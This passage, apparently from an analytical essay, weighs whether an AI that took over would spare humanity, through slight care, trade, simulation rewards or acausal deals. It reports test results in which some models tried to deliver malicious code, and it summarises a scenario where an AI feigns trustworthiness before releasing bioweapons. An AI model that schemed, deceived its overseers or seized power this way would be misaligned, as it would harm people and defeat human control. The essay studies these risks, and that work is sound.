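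This result is worrying for anyone relying on slight care. An AI with a small but real preference for keeping people alive might persuade itself that the people in its way were simulated, or that storing their brain scans counted as keeping them alive. It might do so without ever deciding that its factories mattered more than those people.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

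| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1 percent | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 percent | Harmful or not allowed |
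| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect record here, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same priorities might have gone ahead. The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much the models' priorities had improved. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it said its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had believed them.

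### Why stated concern is weak evidence

Training can teach a model to give considerate answers without making it act considerately during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this happened with Mythos 5, though they lacked the training details needed to confirm it. A misaligned AI planning a takeover would also have a reason to express concern for people, whether or not it felt any, because doing so would make developers more likely to trust it.

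Actions are better evidence, but these experiments mostly test for more than slight care. Mythos 5 would probably have had to abandon its best remaining plan to spare the software's owner, and the managers in the business scenarios had to miss their targets. A dominant AI might have to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare humanity. A model that won't sacrifice its whole task for a stranger might still make a far smaller sacrifice, just as people who eat chicken may pay to protect wild birds.

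A more direct test, which none of these experiments includes, would give a model two almost equally good ways to finish a long task, only one of which harmed someone, without drawing attention to the harm. A model that cared even slightly should nearly always choose the harmless way, provided it noticed the difference.

### One species, and models without power

How strongly human conduct counts as evidence about AIs depends on whether the two are comparable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99 percent chance that slight care is very rare, occurring in one intelligent species in 1,000, and a 1 percent chance that half of all such species have it. They then learn that the only species they can observe has it. The chance that care is rare and this species has it was 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The chance that care is common and this species has it was 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. They should now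 be about 83 percent sure that it is common. A single case can therefore be strong evidence about other evolved species. It is much weaker evidence about AIs if kindness came from something peculiar to evolution, as Yudkowsky argues. Having many human examples does not make the evidence about AIs much stronger, because ranchers, voters and conservationists all inherited much the same brain.

Today's AI models are more like an AI that could take over than humans are, but nobody has observed one with power over humanity. The models in the experiments could complete a task or fail it, and people could switch them off afterwards. A dominant AI would face no such check, and it would probably have had much more training than any model so far. It would also be atypical, because it would have taken power against people's wishes. If some future models care a lot about what people want and others hardly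 at all, the ones that care most are the least likely to seize control.

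## Could anyone else give the AI a reason to keep humans?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them if someone offered it something in return. Humans could offer to work for it. Aliens might one day want to buy humans from it. A civilisation that had built a safe AI might reward misaligned AIs for sparing people, perhaps without ever being in contact with those AIs. Any such offer would have to be worth more than what the AI gave up by keeping humans, but Greenblatt estimates that this is less than a billionth of what the AI could eventually own.

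### Working for a living

People might hope to earn their keep even if AIs could do every job better. Ricardo's theory of trade, known as comparative advantage, seems to support them. Yudkowsky illustrates it in the MIRI essay with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns:

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

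Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them, and swaps 15 for 30 Freedonian buns, Sylvania works 45 hours and Freedonia 25. Both get the same food as before and more free time, even though Freedonia is better at making both.

The swap works because Sylvania gives up fewer buns than Freedonia to make a hot dog. In the time it takes them to make one, Sylvanians could have made 1.5 buns and Freedonians 2.25. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, both countries do better than they would by making everything at home.

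But the theory does not show that the Sylvanians earn enough to live on. It assumes that both countries survive, though a much stronger one could take the other's land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not necessarily gain more from Native Americans' work than from the land they lived on.

An AI could make the same comparison with sunlight. Efficient farming takes 100 kilowatts of sunlight to feed one person. Suppose the AI has a machine that does that person's work on one kilowatt. The AI might give the person up to one kilowatt for their labour, and someone who already owned a farm would gain by accepting. But if the AI took the farm's sunlight, it could run 100 of the machines. It would do better by leaving people the farm only if they were more than 100 times as productive as in this example.

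Making something the AI badly wanted wouldn't help much either, if the AI could get the same thing elsewhere. Bernard Arnault might love a cookie and still refuse to pay $77 for it, because other people sell cookies for less.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as clearing out pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue into cracks. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, which is more than the weight of crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so she guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire them, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

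People and ants would both gain if people could offer the ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house. People can't make this deal because they have no way to tell the ants what they want or what they would give in return. Ants may also be unable to remember a promise.

People can't talk to ants, but an AI could talk to humans, so Grace concludes that communication would not be an obstacle to trade. She is less confident that humans would have anything to sell, because AIs may eventually do everything that people can, whereas ants can do things that people can't. But she notes that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. Humans could offer to surrender in return for being left alone, and their surrender might be worth a lot to an AI that had not yet won.

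Communication also helps less if one side owns the other. A sheepdog understands commands and works for food, but the shepherd decides which dogs may breed and keeps the profits. An AI that found some use for people might likewise keep only as many as it needed and breed them for the work.

The AI might not keep even a good bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to humans, because they could not punish it for breaking a promise. The 2023 letter to a future superintelligence suggests that other AIs would be more willing to trade with one that had respected human property. But those AIs might care only about how it treated agents as powerful as themselves.

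Human labour would therefore protect people mainly until robots could replace them. After that, humans would need somebody else to pay for them.

### Selling humans to aliens

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens who wanted humans to be alive. It could sell them people it had kept alive, or brain scans of people it had killed. Soares and Yudkowsky both accept that this could happen, and Soares thinks humans might make a similar purchase if they met an AI that had wiped out another species. In the comments under Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Soares said his best guess about what people should expect after an AI takeover was "oblivion", but he thought a sale to aliens was more likely than a rescue by distant civilisations.

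The AI might have to wait a very long time to meet aliens who would buy humans or scans of them. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because a closer one would already have reached Earth. If it and the AI expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. The AI would have to keep some two million generations of humans to have living ones to sell by then, whereas it could keep scans just by maintaining an archive.

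The AI might also get more in trade for scans. Aliens who pitied the victims of the takeover would want those particular people back, not their remote descendants, and the AI could sell copies of the same scan to several buyers.

Some aliens might trade only for living humans, perhaps because they did not believe a copy was the same person, or because they suspected the AI of inventing the people in its archive. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep a living population as well as the archive, though a few thousand people would probably be enough, since it could breed more when a buyer appeared.

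Humans might be useful to the AI even before it met any aliens. Aliens could be dangerous, and an AI that wanted to predict their behavior might study the only intelligent species it knew had evolved. But it would learn less and less as the study went on, and it could do much of the work with simulated people.

This depends on which aliens the AI meets and what they want. Soares expects a future controlled by alien buyers would be weird rather than nice.

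### Rewards from outside a simulation

Matolcsi's essay is about a different payer, one who might be watching the AI without its knowledge. The idea is not new. He traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version in his book *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi's plan goes as follows:

1. Humans succeed in building a safe superintelligence and come to own a large part of the universe.
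2. They simulate many worlds that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
3. In some of these worlds a misaligned AI takes over, and the humans outside watch what it does.
4. If it spares the simulated humans and permanently changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the watchers reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.
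5. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether its world is a simulation, the watchers stop it. The most it can expect is a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI that had taken over the real world could not rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare people in the hope of a reward. After changing its code, it could go on to conquer the universe, growing more confident that the universe was real, but by then it could no longer harm the people on Earth. Option value gives an AI a reason to spare people only until it knows more, whereas this promise is meant to hold for at least a billion years.

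Matolcsi has said what he would personally pay:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alive and free on Earth | 10 planets, less a deduction for those it killed while taking over |
| Also makes improvements that he approves of and the inhabitants don't really object to | Another 10 planets |
| Leaves only some humans alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs them as uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious as people are |

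Aliens might be satisfied with a stored archive of humans that nobody runs, but Matolcsi wants the AI to leave his friends and their children physically alive. His offer therefore gives the AI a much stronger reason to keep living people than aliens would.

### How likely must the simulation be?

Let *s* be the chance, in the AI's judgement, that it is in a simulation of this kind. Let *c* be the share of its resources it gives up by sparing humans in the real world, and *R* the reward, measured as a share of the same total. If the AI kills everyone, it gets everything in the real world and nothing in a simulation, which is worth 1 − *s* on average. If it spares them, it gets

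(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) + *sR*.

Sparing them is better when

*sR* > (1 − *s*)*c*.

If the AI gives up one planet and the reward is ten planets, *s* has to be more than one in 11. A smaller chance is enough if the reward is larger. Suppose *s* is one in 1,000, *R* is a millionth and *c* is a ten-billionth, the figure used earlier for option value. The left side is then a billionth, which is ten times the right side. The AI therefore spares people even though it is 99.9 percent sure that nobody is watching.

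Ten planets would not be nearly enough for an AI that wanted to settle other galaxies, because it would lose far more by waiting. Matolcsi accepts this, and adds that the AI might also lose territory to expanding aliens while it waited. He estimates that it would lose at most one part in 100 million in a year, or about 0.8 parts per billion in a month. He would promise such an AI more than it lost, and thinks enough people would join him to bring the total promised to about one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. *s* would have to be more than about one in 120 for that reward to outweigh the most the AI could lose in a month.

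An AI with modest goals would be much easier to persuade. If it wanted only to go on existing, it would gain almost nothing from using Earth, but failing the test could end its existence. Matolcsi would ask such an AI for more than human survival. He would guarantee its existence if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, and give it a 50 percent chance of survival if it only spared people.

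### Would the AI believe it?

Soares had argued in an earlier essay that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build. An AI could test this by solving problems that take enormous computing power but whose answers are easy to check. Matolcsi agrees that humans today could not fool a superintelligence. But the simulators he imagines would own galaxies and have their own superintelligences, and an AI that stopped to run the test would lose the reward.

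Soares also asked why anyone running a simulation would reward kindness to humans, when they might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well or for filling space with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans would obviously be interested in the moment when Earth built advanced AI, so an AI that wondered who was simulating that moment would probably think of them first. He admits that the AI might think of too many other possible simulators, or refuse to give up a real planet for hypothetical ones.

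A commenter objected that the AI could do the same. After taking over, it could simulate young AIs that kill everyone and reward them, to reassure its earlier self that killing people was the better choice. Matolcsi answered that running the simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards, and that humans could offer larger rewards than the AI would. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI that wanted only as much matter as possible would not give up that much to take it.

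The humans who promised the rewards might also change their minds. Once they had survived, they would no longer be afraid and could use the planets for something else. One reader compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult who had solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures would probably do it. The reader doubted this, because future people who used resources only for what they ultimately valued might mind losing even that much.

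Like an AI's slight care for humans, the plan would do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself, because an AI would give up a few planets' worth of reward for a better chance of gaining control of the universe.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade would not require anyone to build a simulation. Suppose two old friends have lost touch but still know each other well enough to predict what the other will do. Each leaves money to the other's children only because each expects the other to do the same. Both families gain, although the friends never discussed it.

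Humans and a misaligned AI might trade in this way if they existed in different parts of reality. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event that could go several ways goes all of them, in separate branches that can no longer affect each other. Humanity might build a safe AI in some branches and lose control in others. The argument then runs:

1. Humans in a successful branch would give up some planets to save people in a failed one.
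2. The AI in the failed branch would give up Earth if it got more of what it wanted elsewhere. If it wants paperclips, it is glad of paperclips in any branch.
3. Neither can contact the other, but each can work out how the other is likely to think.
4. The humans make paperclips only if they predict that the AI will spare its own humans.
5. The AI realises that there will be more paperclips in total if it is the sort of AI that spares people, so it spares them.

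Distant civilisations in our own universe could make the same offer, even if no signal could ever travel between them and the AI.

Soares thinks people mistake this kind of reasoning for friendliness. An AI that used it would still be trying to get as many paperclips as possible. If the humans were going to give it planets regardless of what it did, it would take the planets and kill everyone anyway. The prediction in step 4 therefore has to depend on what the AI will actually do, and somebody has to give up real planets.

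He doubts that the successful humans would want to. They could fill those planets with happy people of their own, and he thinks one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi agrees that this is a bad deal for someone who only wants to maximize happiness. But many people would give up a few distant planets to stop an AI killing their friends, and they could give these from their own share without asking anyone else.

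The payers would also have many other uses for their resources. AIs from different failed branches would want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks, and the humans would have to guess which AIs to pay. Matolcsi suggests that they simulate how misaligned AIs arise and divide the payments among the AIs' goals in proportion to how often each goal appears. Other AIs might also make offers. One could offer a paperclip maker two planets' worth of paperclips for every planet it turned into staples. The paperclip maker could still accept a deal for Earth, since it could turn other planets into staples, but humans' friends would have to offer more than two planets' worth of paperclips to match what it could get elsewhere for giving up one planet.

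Soares's deeper objection is that all this relies on the charity of strangers. If distant beings are that generous, he argues, they could recreate the dead in their own simulations without trading with an AI. He is also unimpressed by the suggestion that people today help to save themselves by being willing to spend resources on saving others. He compares them to a child who watches a fireman rescue someone and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong.

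### Can the winners afford it?

Greenblatt replied that the AI would need to be offered only a tiny amount. He guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that offering the AI resources equal to a hundred-millionth of what it could expect to own would be enough to stop it killing everyone. Even if evolved life controlled only a thousandth of all resources, he thinks it could offer that much quite easily.

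The payment depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Suppose a share *h* of them build safe AI and the rest lose control, and each ends up with the same amount of resources. A misaligned AI gives up *c* to spare its humans. For it to gain, the successful civilisations must each pay a share *y* of what they own such that

*hy* > (1 − *h*)*c*.

The table uses a billionth for *c*, Greenblatt's upper limit for preserving Earth.

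| Share of civilisations that succeed | What each must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 billionth of its resources |
| 1 in 10 | 9 billionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 millionth |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 1 billion | Everything it has |
| 1 in 10 billion | Ten times what it has |

Soares warns that someone who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of success should not assume the second row applies. The 10 percent may only describe our ignorance about whether the problem is easy or hard. If it is hard, nearly every branch that resembles ours will fail too, leaving few to help the others. He gave the example of a humanity that needed 75 coin tosses in a row to come up heads. Only one branch in 38 billion trillion would succeed, and its people could hardly get a single star for the others in exchange for everything they had.

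Branches that split from ours long ago would have more varied fates, since different people would have been born in them. But their inhabitants would have less reason to care about us in particular, and there would be many more doomed populations they could help instead.

Greenblatt thought the figure of 75 tosses far too pessimistic. He argued that if one researcher's work lowers the risk of takeover by one part in ten billion, and a single quantum event before his birth decided whether he would exist, then a very small change can move the chance of success by about that much. Success should therefore not be vastly rarer than one in ten billion. He called the argument messy and admitted that success as rare as that would still make trade difficult. As the table shows, the winners would not own enough to trade for Earth's preservation. But they could trade for uploads with 1 percent of what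 they owned, if Greenblatt is right that uploads would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Soares later conceded some points, after he and Matolcsi began to draw up a bet on the question. He agreed that simulators could find suitable AIs to reward, for instance by watching for real aliens who were about to build one. He also accepted that a misaligned AI should take such an offer if it could not tell which situation it was in. He still thought the secrecy added nothing, because a civilisation that gives an AI two stars in return for the AI giving one to its makers could instead buy the makers for one star and give them the other. He therefore still regarded the scheme as a sale to aliens, but he no longer thought it extremely rare for the buyers to be keeping their side of a bargain rather than following a whim.

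Acausal trade also requires an AI that reasons acausally. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who reason this way won't necessarily end up with the most resources. The AI that takes over might care only about what its actions cause, in which case it would ignore an offer from another branch but might still worry that it was in a simulation. This is partly why Matolcsi wants to run real simulations. He agrees that for an AI that reasons acausally, one large payment would work as well as a million small ones.

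### Offers to do the opposite

Other agents could use the same methods against humans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AIs that mainly want whatever gets them rewarded or selected. Such an AI might help with a takeover because it expects future AIs to reward it, or because it believes one of them is simulating it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that many of these AIs would be satisfied with very little. Humans could therefore secure their cooperation with a small reward, but a misaligned AI could do the same.

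These incentives don't have to cancel out. Any species that had feared its own AI would have some reason to offer resources in exchange for the survival of others in the same position, while few agents would want humans dead as an end in itself. An AI that offered rewards to recruit helpers for a takeover would mostly be trying to gain power. After the takeover, it would have much less reason to keep offering rewards for anyone's death.

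People could threaten to run copies of an AI and make them suffer unless it spared humanity. Soares thinks a sensible AI would ignore this, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. Matolcsi rejects such threats as immoral, and says he wants every AI in his simulations to end up glad that it was created. But a civilisation known to trade resources for the safety of distant humans could become a target for threats. An AI that would otherwise have left people alone might threaten to kill them to get those resources. When a commenter warned Matolcsi that acausal trade could be "really scary", he agreed not to make a blanket commitment while nobody knew how to deal with blackmail. He proposed instead to keep his promise only if it turned out to have no serious extra drawbacks.

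## What kind of life would the surviving humans have?

An AI with a reason to keep humans alive might not leave them as they are. It could redesign their bodies, edit their minds or make them follow the customs of one decade forever, and it might do any of this because it cared about them. Soares expects most forms of slight care to go wrong in ways like these. Christiano thinks an AI that was trying to help people would notice if they hated the help.

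### Getting what they want

Soares told Christiano that there are many ways an AI could give weaker agents what they want, and that most of them would be ruinous. If it used a trillionth of its resources to grant wishes, perhaps only the most careful wishers would end up alive and well. Soares also asks about a baby, which wants milk and company now but would want other things as an adult. He asks whether an AI that served the baby's present wishes would let it grow up at all.

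The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists other things that a slightly caring AI might do:

- Grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies out the first time somebody wishes for it.
- Keep people apart so that they can't kill each other, and let most of them ruin their own minds or lives with badly chosen wishes.
- Build a small world that satisfies every desire people seem to have, including spite and revenge.
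- Govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however far people outgrow them.
- Let people change, but steer the changes to suit itself.
- Copy everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there, so that the first people to master it become dictators until the stars die.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to care about people, so they don't predict any of these outcomes. They think readers who hear "cares a little" imagine a kind human, who already shares most of the readers' values.

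Freezing human values could lock in wrongs that people don't recognize, because they tend to approve of their own values. An AI that had preserved British law as it stood in 1726 would still be protecting the Atlantic slave trade. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that had learned every human value except the wish for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and make people live it over and over.

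### Editing the parasites

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* responds to the hope that an AI would protect humans as conservationists protect wildlife. People protect some species more than others. They work to save pandas but let giant earwigs die out, and many would gladly get rid of malaria-carrying mosquitoes. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the flesh around them. With good enough technology, people might engineer the larvae to numb the flesh first, or the flies to lay their eggs in plants.

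Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's small preference for preserving humans would not stay separate from its other preferences, just as people's wish to preserve nature is mixed up with their dislike of pain. Such an AI might find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people who never felt lonely, or who had no music.

People have already gone further than editing screwworms. In the twentieth century, the American government wiped them out across the United States by releasing billions of sterilised males. It did this mainly to protect cattle, not out of affection for the flies.

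Dogs are a better comparison for an AI that was fond of humans. People love dogs and have bred them into shapes they like. Bulldogs have such large heads and narrow hips that, in one British survey, more than 80 percent of their litters needed a caesarean.

### Asking the beneficiary

Christiano asked Soares to picture humans arriving at the planet of a weaker species that could explain clearly what it wanted. One alien is hopeful that the humans won't murder them all, because the humans would gain nothing by it and seem to care a little, so they might leave the aliens alone with a tiny share of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will transform alien society in a way the aliens find as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second alien is probably wrong, because people who try to respect somebody's wishes often leave them some say over their own lives and stop if they object. He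 accepts that some utilitarians might press on regardless, but thinks this is unusual.

Soares thinks an AI would need to work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Christiano asks only that it avoid doing things people consider as bad as death.

This is a good answer to most of the examples on the website. People would protest if the AI tried to take away their music, or if its laws were a thousand years out of date, and an AI that listened would stop. It works less well for changes that people come to like. Soares's main worry is that people would approve every step and still end up in a world they would have hated at the start.

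Surviving humans might gradually become very different people, even if the AI asked permission for every change. For example, a woman might ask the AI to remove her fear of public speaking, then her shyness, and later her grief for her father. After each change, a slightly different person decides what to ask for next. If each version is 95 percent like the one before, only about 8 percent of the original is left after 50 changes.

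Asking also helps only if the AI cares about what people want. Developers reward models for answers that people like, so training might instead make the AI want human approval. It could then satisfy that desire by making creatures that approve of everything. A reader of Greenblatt's notes expected that any concern for humans that survived in an AI that took over would almost always lead to something like this, with crude simulated humans constantly praising the AI's work.

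Soares conceded that an AI might warp people instead of killing them. He added that it might also confine them and then give them more power than they could handle, and he compared them to teenagers who can permanently commit themselves to foolish philosophies.

### Has a stored person survived?

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts a person uploaded without consent as dead if they would object on reflection, either to the copying itself or to what happened to them afterwards. If the AI uploaded two people in the same way, one could therefore count as dead and the other as alive, because only one of them would object.

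Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. He thinks most of them would call it death if factories destroyed their bodies and the AI later ran stored copies of their brains. He therefore saw no need to mention such cases when he said that everyone would die. Christiano partly persuaded him that leaving them out could mislead people, and he considered adding a footnote.

Philosophers lean the same way as the people Soares meets. In a 2020 survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 27 percent thought the person survives. Philosophers were more evenly divided about a machine that destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter, which 40 percent called death and 35 percent survival.

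In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) considers whether anyone could outlive their body in this way. In the usual argument against it, a scanner copies a person without harming her. She then meets her copy, and she would hardly agree to die just because the copy exists. It is hard to see why destroying her during the scan would turn the copy into her. The usual argument in favour is that a person's body replaces most of its atoms over the years, so her survival must depend on her memories and character, which an accurate upload would share.

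Some members of the public are more willing to be uploaded. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* found that a growing number of people would upload themselves if their bodies were dying, though they might well refuse while healthy. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about themselves 200 years from now, after an upload that destroyed their brain, as about themselves today. But people who answer a survey about freezing the dead are not typical of the public.

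Consent would also mean less if the AI controlled the alternatives. One of Greenblatt's critics imagined an AI that let people choose between dying, living in a basic shelter, and being uploaded with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people might choose uploading, but the critic doubted that their consent would be free. Greenblatt called such cases messy but thinks they matter little in practice. Keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources, he argues, and an AI that cared about them would avoid uploading anyone who saw it as death.

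If the AI stores scans of people but never runs them, those people experience nothing. If the scans are run, what happens to those people depends on who runs them and why. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later, and he thinks this covers nearly all the hopes and fears people should have.

### The ending of AI 2027

In the "race" ending, one of two in the scenario AI 2027, the AI kills all humans but keeps scans of their brains. By 2030 a single misaligned AI runs most of the world's industry. It builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill people hiding in bunkers or submarines. Robots then scan the victims' brains "for future study or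 revival".

By 2035 the AI has covered Earth with laboratories and data centres. It has also bred creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in something like offices all day, reading about what the AI is doing and enthusiastically approving of it, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives.

This is extinction by Greenblatt's definition, because nobody consented to the scans and the office creatures are not the people who died, just as a corgi is not the wolf it descends from. If the AI later revived the scanned people and they were content with what had happened, he would no longer count them as dead, but the scenario doesn't mention any revivals.

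The ending also shows how an AI might keep the part of humanity it had learned to want, in this case approval. Christiano's advice to ask the beneficiaries would not help the creatures, because they would say they were delighted.

### Permanent disempowerment

Humans who survived in their own bodies could live well and still have lost most of their future. Vladimir Nesov calls this permanent disempowerment in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He imagines AIs that give humanity a tiny share of the universe and look after it very well. They could end disease and poverty, because they would have the knowledge and would need very little matter. But people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs, because that would take resources the AIs had kept for themselves.

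*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a more political definition. Survivors are permanently disempowered if they have no meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and no realistic way to regain it. A country that lets an AI run its railways is not disempowered in this sense if it can still change the AI's instructions or replace the AI.

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically limit the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Nesov's future would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. *Levels of Doom* ranks it between extinction and "eutopia", a future that goes really well, and warns that people who want superintelligence for its own sake may not care about the difference.

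Even with efficient farming, a population of eight billion that grew by 1 percent a year would reach a limit in about 540 years, when it would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

If the AI held the population at a fixed size, births could not exceed deaths. If it also cured ageing and every disease, most deaths would come from injuries, which now kill roughly one person in 2,000 each year. A population of eight billion would then have room for only about four million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. Soares described the best future he could imagine from a slightly caring AI as limited and "ultimately-childless".

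Nesov does not expect the survivors to be miserable. He argues that farm animals suffer as a side effect of how people get meat and eggs from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have nothing to get from humans. This is reassuring if the AI keeps people for their own sake, but less so if it keeps them to study or sell.

Nesov's future, in which humans survive without real power, may be possible across a wide range of how much the AIs value people. One reader called it a "very fragile equilibrium", because people would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less and would share real power if the AIs valued them slightly more. But Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. If sharing power means giving humans a tenth of those resources, an AI could care about humans 100 million times more than it needed to for their survival and still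 leave them powerless.

### A kind master

Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if the AI treated them perfectly. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old theory of freedom called republicanism. In Pettit's account, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests. This is true even if it never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that the stronger party doesn't have to answer to anyone for what it does.

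A slave whose easy-going master never gives orders is still unfree by this standard, because the master could start giving them at any time. A citizen can be free even though the government interferes with her by taxing her every month, because she can challenge it in court and help vote it out.

Sparrow argues that people ruled by a friendly AI would not be free just because it asked them what they wanted and then did it. Citizens are free under a government only if it loses power when it fails to convince them, and in the end this depends on their being able to overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. He allows that they might be free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against them, but he doubts that anyone could build such a limit. Even if someone could, the AI's fixed idea of what was good for people might come to differ from their own.

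Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks humans living under an AI would fail it. They would have good reason to please the AI, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans because a change in the AI's mood could ruin them.

Nesov, by contrast, believes a superintelligence could shape the world around people and still leave their decisions to them. He points out that humans already live within the laws of physics, and nobody thinks physics coerces them. But an AI, unlike the laws of physics, could change how it treats people, which is what worries Sparrow.

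Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* describes another reply, by the philosopher Morgan Luck. He agrees that a superintelligence would reduce human freedom, but says this would not be bad if the AI wanted people to have as much freedom as possible while it kept enough power to step in for the right reasons. This may be a good answer for a well-aligned AI, but it offers little comfort after a takeover, because an AI that seized power against people's wishes, and would spend only a billionth of its resources on them, is not trying to make them as free as possible.

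Many people have lived under rulers they could not remove and still found their lives worth living. Sparrow gives a strong reason to avoid a takeover, but no reason to think the survivors would be better off dead.

### How long would the protection last?

People under a dominant AI would have nobody to appeal to if it changed its mind, and no court could make it pay compensation. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and their allies, but Congress took the hills in 1877, three years after an expedition found gold there. The tribes were eventually able to sue, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them compensation, which they have refused because they want the land.

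In the AI 2027 scenario, humans live well between losing control and dying. They lose their last plausible chance of controlling the AI at the end of 2027. Over the next two years, AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people who have lost their jobs collect luxurious incomes. Each week without a betrayal makes humans trust the AI more, but it is only waiting until it is sure a betrayal would succeed.

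That AI was pretending, but one that sincerely kept people because it was unsure of its goals would also be a poor protector, since its reason to keep them might disappear once it made up its mind. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of deciding against keeping them. People would then have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. An AI that had settled other galaxies might never bother to take Earth back, because Earth would be a tiny part of what it owned. But people could not know this, and would have to hope that the AI never found a use for Earth.

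The smallpox virus is an example of something people keep only in case they need it. After vaccination wiped out the disease, laboratories destroyed or handed over their samples until only two collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Organization's member states have repeatedly set a date for destroying these too, then postponed it because researchers might still learn something from them.

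An unsure AI would also want to keep people in whatever form was most useful to it. This could protect them from editing, because an AI that might later want humans as they are would not want to alter them all. But it might also stop them from changing themselves. The Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which breeds mice for research, limits genetic change in its standard strain by regularly restarting it from frozen embryos, so today's mice stay close to those scientists used years ago. An AI could do the same with a human reserve, replacing each population that had drifted too far with a new one from the archive.

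The AI might also experiment on people. An AI keeps its options open to learn which one it wants, and it could learn more about what humans are worth by testing them than by leaving them alone.

The way survivors lived would therefore depend largely on why the AI had kept them:

| Why the AI keeps people | What it would want to preserve | What could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| It cares slightly about what they want | People who can say what they want | A change in its values |
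| It likes human approval | Anything that approves | A more reliable source of approval |
| It is unsure of its goals | An unchanged sample | Making up its mind |
| It hopes to sell them to aliens | Healthy people, or scans | A sale, or giving up on finding a buyer |
| It expects a reward for leaving them free | Free people | Deciding that nobody will pay, unless it has already changed its own code |

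Only the AIs in the first and last rows would have a reason to care whether people had any say in their own lives.

### Lives worse than death

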